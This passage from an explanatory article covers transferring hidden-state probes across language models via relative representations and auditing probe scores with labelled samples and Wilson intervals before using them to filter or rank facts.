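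Moving a probe to a different model takes more work because the two models' hidden states don't share coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes hidden states relative to a shared set of reference examples, so one probe can work on several models. On maths problems, transferred probes reached an AUROC of 78.0%, 3.8 points below probes trained on the target model itself, and the losses on trivia were smaller. Transfer seemed less reliable for models with low accuracy. AUROC measures only ranking, so the scores would still need recalibrating for each model.

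### What a passed audit allows

An audit can justify filtering even if the scores are poor probabilities. Suppose someone wants at least 95% of the kept facts to be correct, and an audit finds that 291 of 300 labelled facts above the threshold are correct. That is 97%, but the lower bound of the Wilson interval is 94.4%, so they would need a few more labels or a slightly higher threshold. Ranking requires less, since a good AUROC within relations is enough to send the most doubtful birthplaces to a human checker first, even if the scores are poorly calibrated.

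This kind of audit has to be most thorough when a score of 0.9 is presented as the probability that a fact is true. About 90% of the facts scored near 0.9 must be correct, with a reasonably narrow interval around that estimate, and this must hold for both famous and obscure subjects and for each relation in use. The result applies only to the collection, prompt and model version audited, so changing any of them requires a new sample of labels.

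Every label in the audit marks whether a fact is true in the world, so none of these results supports the claim that the model is 90% committed to a fact. Supporting that claim requires the separate commitment tests.
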